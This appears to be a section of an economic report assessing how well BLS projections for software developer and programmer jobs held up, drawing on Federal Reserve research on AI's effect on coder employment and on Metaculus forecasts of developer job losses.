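The table compares some of BLS's past projections for software jobs with later counts. The first two rows come from Alpert and Auyer's *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (2003), and the third from Handel's study of occupations considered at risk from automation. The last two compare BLS's counts for 2024 with projections reported in CIO's *U.S. expects drop in programming jobs, but gains in IT jobs overall* (2015). Changes in classification may have distorted the last two comparisons.

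| Period | Occupation | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | Computer programmers | +48% | +41% |
| 1988–2000 | Systems analysts | +53% | +62% |
| 2008–18 | Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| 2014–24 | Software developers | +17% | +53% |
| 2014–24 | Computer programmers | −8% | −63% |

BLS got the direction right every time, but since 2008 it has badly misjudged the size of the changes. Some of the error in the 2014–24 cycle could come from employers giving programmers the title of developer. Combining the two occupations removes that problem, but BLS still projected growth of only 11 percent, while actual growth was 26 percent.

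The accuracy of the 1988–2000 projection for programmers was partly luck. When Alpert and Auyer recalculated it using the actual size of each industry and BLS's projected staffing patterns, the error rose from 5 to 27.5 percent. When they used the projected industry sizes and the actual staffing patterns, the error was 22.8 percent. BLS had most likely underestimated growth in the industries that employed programmers and overestimated programmers' share of jobs in those industries, and the two errors nearly canceled out.

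BLS has not always been too cautious about computing, and its projections for 1996-2006 appear to have been too optimistic. *Projected employment growth in information technology occupations, 1996-2006* gave expected growth of 109 percent for computer engineers and 103 percent for systems analysts. BLS never fully checked those figures. *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) leaves out occupations because BLS had revised its classification of them. Its industry counts show that computer and data processing services added about 770,000 jobs, compared with the 1.3 million BLS had projected.

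BLS has also overestimated the effect of automation on jobs. It projected that jobs for machine operators, fabricators and laborers would grow 1.1 percent between 1988 and 2000, but they grew 13.6 percent, mainly because automation reduced demand for these workers less than BLS had expected. Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, found a similar error for office work. BLS had expected computerized equipment to slow the growth of clerical jobs, but several large clerical occupations grew faster than it projected.

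More recently, BLS has compared its projections with a naive model that assumes every occupation keeps its share of total employment. For computer and mathematical occupations, BLS's projections were modestly more accurate. *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which covers 2014–24, reports that BLS's projected employment share for these occupations was off by 0.45 percentage points, while the naive model was off by 0.62. For 2008–18, the errors were 0.51 percentage points for BLS and 0.58 for the naive model.

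This record gives little reason to think that BLS tends to be too optimistic about developers. But all of these projections covered periods that ended before coding tools could do much work on their own.

### Reassured readers and their critics

In February 2025, the finance website Investopedia concluded from the 2023–33 projections that tech workers might have less to worry about than people think. The technology news site Slashdot summarized the article under a stronger headline, *AI May Not Impact Tech-Sector Employment, Projects US Department of Labor*. The headline misreported BLS, whose economists had called the effects on developers highly uncertain.

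Coverage in September 2026 used BLS's new exposure categories to offer similar reassurance, listing well-paid jobs that are highly exposed to AI but still growing. Most of that growth is a BLS projection and hasn't happened yet, so the lists are not independent evidence that those jobs are safe. They show only that BLS does not consider exposure alone enough reason to project decline.

Cory Stahle, an economist at the job site Indeed, was not surprised that BLS projected many new developer jobs for 2024–34. In Briefly's *The 15 jobs projected to have the best growth over a decade*, he attributes the expected growth to enthusiasm about AI. AI companies hire too few people to account for much of that growth. Crane and Soto (2026) estimated in *AI and Coder Employment* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ fewer than 15,000 people. Six times that number, to allow for startups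 and AI groups at other technology companies, would still be less than 2 percent of US coders. If AI is to create 175,000 developer jobs by 2035, most will have to be at companies that use AI or build it into other products.

Many developers who commented on the Slashdot article were skeptical. One had used a coding agent to do a week's work in a few hours, and thought companies could lay off 80 percent of their junior and mid-level developers. Another replied that the work was a small new program, while most developers maintain large systems built over many years. That objection was reasonable in early 2025, but it has weakened as the tools have improved.

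A third commenter said that executives were already holding off on hiring because they expected AI to save them money soon. Crane and Soto later made a similar argument. If hiring and firing are expensive, a company that expects AI to replace some of its workers may freeze hiring before the tools have saved any labor. Developer employment growth could therefore slow because of AI even if the tools had not yet made developers much more productive, and it could recover if companies found they had expected too much of AI.

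### The 27.5 percent fall in programming jobs

In March 2025, the Washington Post reported that programmer employment had fallen 27.5 percent in two years, to its lowest level since 1980, while developer employment had fallen only 0.3 percent. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution thought the rise in programmer unemployment looked at least partly like an early effect of AI, according to Slashdot's *US Programming Jobs Plunge 27.5% in Two Years*. Other economists pointed to high interest rates and the technology industry's contraction after the pandemic.

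The website New Bearings describes the 27.5 percent as a fall in a twelve-month average. That implies monthly data, so the Post almost certainly used the household survey (CPS). That survey included few programmers, who were only about 0.29 percent of its workers in 2022. The survey also interviews the same households repeatedly, so twelve months of data contain far fewer than twelve independent samples.

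If the first annual average was based on 300 different programmers and the second on about 220, sampling error alone could easily move the measured fall by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The true fall could then be 15 percent or 40 percent, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Changing job titles are a more serious problem. A share of 0.29 percent corresponds to about 455,000 programmers in 2022, three times the 147,400 in BLS's base-year figures, which rely mainly on the employer survey. Evidently many people who call themselves programmers work for employers who classify them as something else. If they started calling themselves developers, the household survey would show a fall in programming jobs.

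But a switch between these two titles cannot explain the whole decline. A 27.5 percent fall from 455,000 is about 125,000 people. If they had all become developers, developer employment in the household survey should have risen by about 6 percent, but it fell 0.3 percent. Combined employment in the two occupations fell by roughly 5 percent. Since the pandemic, the household survey has also shown weaker growth in total employment than payroll data, which accounts for a small part of the combined decline.

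BLS's base-year figures, by contrast, show that combined employment of programmers and developers grew 4 percent between 2022 and 2024, as programmer employment fell 18 percent and developer employment rose 6 percent. The sources all show a sharp fall in programming jobs, but they differ on whether combined employment in the two occupations rose or fell.

Crane and Soto consider the employer survey more accurate, partly because employers report both the occupation and the industry. But the survey's published figures average three years of responses, so a sudden fall in hiring would take time to show up fully. The same lag affects BLS's base-year counts, which weakens the two-year check on the developer projection.

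It is hard to say how much of the decline in programmers' employment AI caused. Their employment was already falling about 7 percent a year before ChatGPT was released. At that rate, it would have fallen almost 14 percent over two years, which is about half the decline the Post reported and most of the decline in BLS's figures.

### The Federal Reserve study

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied a broader group of workers. They used O*NET's ratings of how important programming is to each occupation to select the most coding-intensive ones, which together made up 3.7 percent of employment. Software developers were a little over a third of this group. O*NET has no programming rating for developers, but Crane and Soto included them because the duties developers describe in surveys involve a lot of coding.

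Crane and Soto chose coders because these workers should be among the first affected by AI. Computer and mathematical occupations made up 3.4 percent of the workforce but accounted for more than a third of queries to Anthropic's Claude in early 2025. Crane and Soto also cite Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who confirmed with newer Anthropic data that programmers and developers were still highly exposed to AI.

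The number of coders grew about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and about 1 percent a year afterwards. But interest rates also rose and spending on online services weakened in 2022, so the slowdown may be due to weakness in the industries that employ coders rather than to AI.

To separate these effects, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. They then measured whether actual employment moved away from this estimate after ChatGPT's release:

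ln *E* − ln *Z* = *a* + *bP* + *ct* + *dPt*

*E* is the actual number of coders, *Z* is the number expected from industry growth, *t* is time, and *P* is 0 before November 2022 and 1 afterwards. The important coefficient is *d*, the change in the yearly trend. For comparison, Crane and Soto repeated the calculation for the 20% of workers least exposed to AI. The table shows *d* in percentage points a year.

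| Group | All years | Without 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coders in all industries | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Coders in coding-intensive industries | −3.6 | −5.9 |
| Workers least exposed to AI | +0.3 (not significant) | −1.0 |

Crane and Soto's main estimate is that something specific to coding jobs has reduced their growth by about 3 percentage points a year. Over three years, that comes to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. This does not mean that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since the number of coders still rose and many people who would have become coders probably found other work.

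The comparison with less exposed workers makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation. However, the method seems to set expected employment too high, because even before ChatGPT, employment in the least exposed jobs was falling behind its expected level by 3.9 percent a year. A constant error would not bias the estimate, but this problem is a reason to be wary of the exact number.

The timing isn't clear evidence that AI was the cause either. A statistical test detected a sudden change in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out, although the gap between actual and expected employment didn't widen significantly until mid-2024. A 2022 tax change also made software development more expensive, because companies could no longer deduct research costs immediately. When Crane and Soto made their group of coding occupations about a quarter larger or smaller, about half the estimates lost statistical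 significance, though nearly all remained negative.

The study still challenges the BLS projection that developers would take a growing share of jobs in their industries. Crane and Soto found that coders as a group have done worse on this measure since 2022. Their estimate doesn't apply directly to developers, since the group also includes programmers and database administrators, whose shares BLS expects to fall.

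The industries that employ many developers have slowed too. Since ChatGPT's release, payroll employment has fallen about 1.3 percent a year in computer systems design and hardly changed at software publishers. BLS's projections for 2024–34 imply annual growth of about 1.5 percent and 1.8 percent, respectively. The slowdown may be a temporary correction, because Crane and Soto found that employment in coding-intensive industries was about where it would have been had pre-pandemic growth continued. These industries had hired rapidly during the pandemic and then stopped. If they do not start growing again soon, BLS's projection for developers will be hard to meet, whatever happens to developers' share of jobs.

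### Young workers and job listings

Total employment can hide a change in who gets hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) compared workers of different ages within the occupations most exposed to AI. According to Crane and Soto's summary, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell about 12 percent relative to the least exposed ones.

Crane and Soto estimate that this difference would amount to about 475,000 jobs if all of it represented lost jobs. The figure is close to their own estimate for coders, but it covers many other occupations and only one age group, so the similarity doesn't strongly confirm that estimate. The decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured is also relative, so it could partly reflect employment growth in less exposed jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found little effect of generative AI on workers' pay or employment.

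If AI mainly reduces hiring of beginners, a student choosing a degree could face a much worse job market than BLS's projection suggests. BLS does not divide its projection for developers by age or experience. Companies could employ more developers in total while hiring fewer graduates, at least until they ran short of experienced staff.

Job listings for software developers on Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, stayed mostly flat from 2024, and had begun to edge up by March 2026, according to Crane and Soto. Much of the fall happened before AI coding tools were very capable, and it followed a hiring boom. Listings differ from the openings BLS projects, but they are probably more useful to someone looking for a first job.

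### Forecasters who expect a decline

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expect developer employment to fall. The table shows the forecasts in the site's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on December 5, 2026, next to the changes that BLS's 2025–35 projection would imply if growth were steady. All figures are changes from 2025.

| Year | Metaculus median | Middle half of forecast | BLS, if growth is steady |
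|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −1.4% | −6.5% to +2.5% | +2.0% |
| 2030 | −6.7% | −21.9% to +5.3% | +5.0% |
| 2035 | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% | +10.2% |

If both percentages applied to BLS's count for 2025, the Metaculus median would mean about 1,539,000 developers in 2035, about 354,000 fewer than BLS projects. The forecasters are very uncertain, but they give less than a one-in-four chance that growth will be as high as BLS projects.

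BLS and Metaculus disagree partly about the whole economy. BLS assumes full employment in 2035 and projects that total employment will grow 3.5 percent, while the median Metaculus forecast is a fall of 2.2 percent. That gap of about 6 percentage points is much smaller than the 21-point gap for developers, so most of the disagreement is specific to software jobs. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* lists developers among the occupations with the largest expected declines.

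In Metaculus' *Software Developers*, the forecaster Nathan Metzger argues that developers have almost no chance of legal protection from automation and will be an early sign of job losses elsewhere. Another forecaster, Adonis da Silva, thinks AI could become excellent at software development within two years without eliminating most developers' roles. Patrick Molgaard argues that displacement can be slow, citing BLS's example of film processing, where employment took five years to halve after the work was effectively obsolete. But halving in five years would be far outside anything BLS projects for developers.

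The same forecasters expect developers' median hourly pay to rise 9.7 percent by 2035, compared with 3 percent for all workers. Median pay could rise while employment falls if companies cut junior positions and kept their more experienced, better-paid developers.

Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* whether existing tools for understanding the economy can keep pace with technology. As Metaculus's chief executive, Turan has an obvious interest in the answer. The forecast for developers also comes from only 61 people, who have no long record of predicting employment in individual occupations ten years ahead. But they can revise their forecasts whenever AI improves, whereas BLS updates its projections only once a year.

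Employment in 2027 will be the first test of the two sides' forecasts, but it may not show which is right. The forecasts for that year differ by only about 3 percentage points, and the household survey and BLS's own figures have recently differed by more than that.
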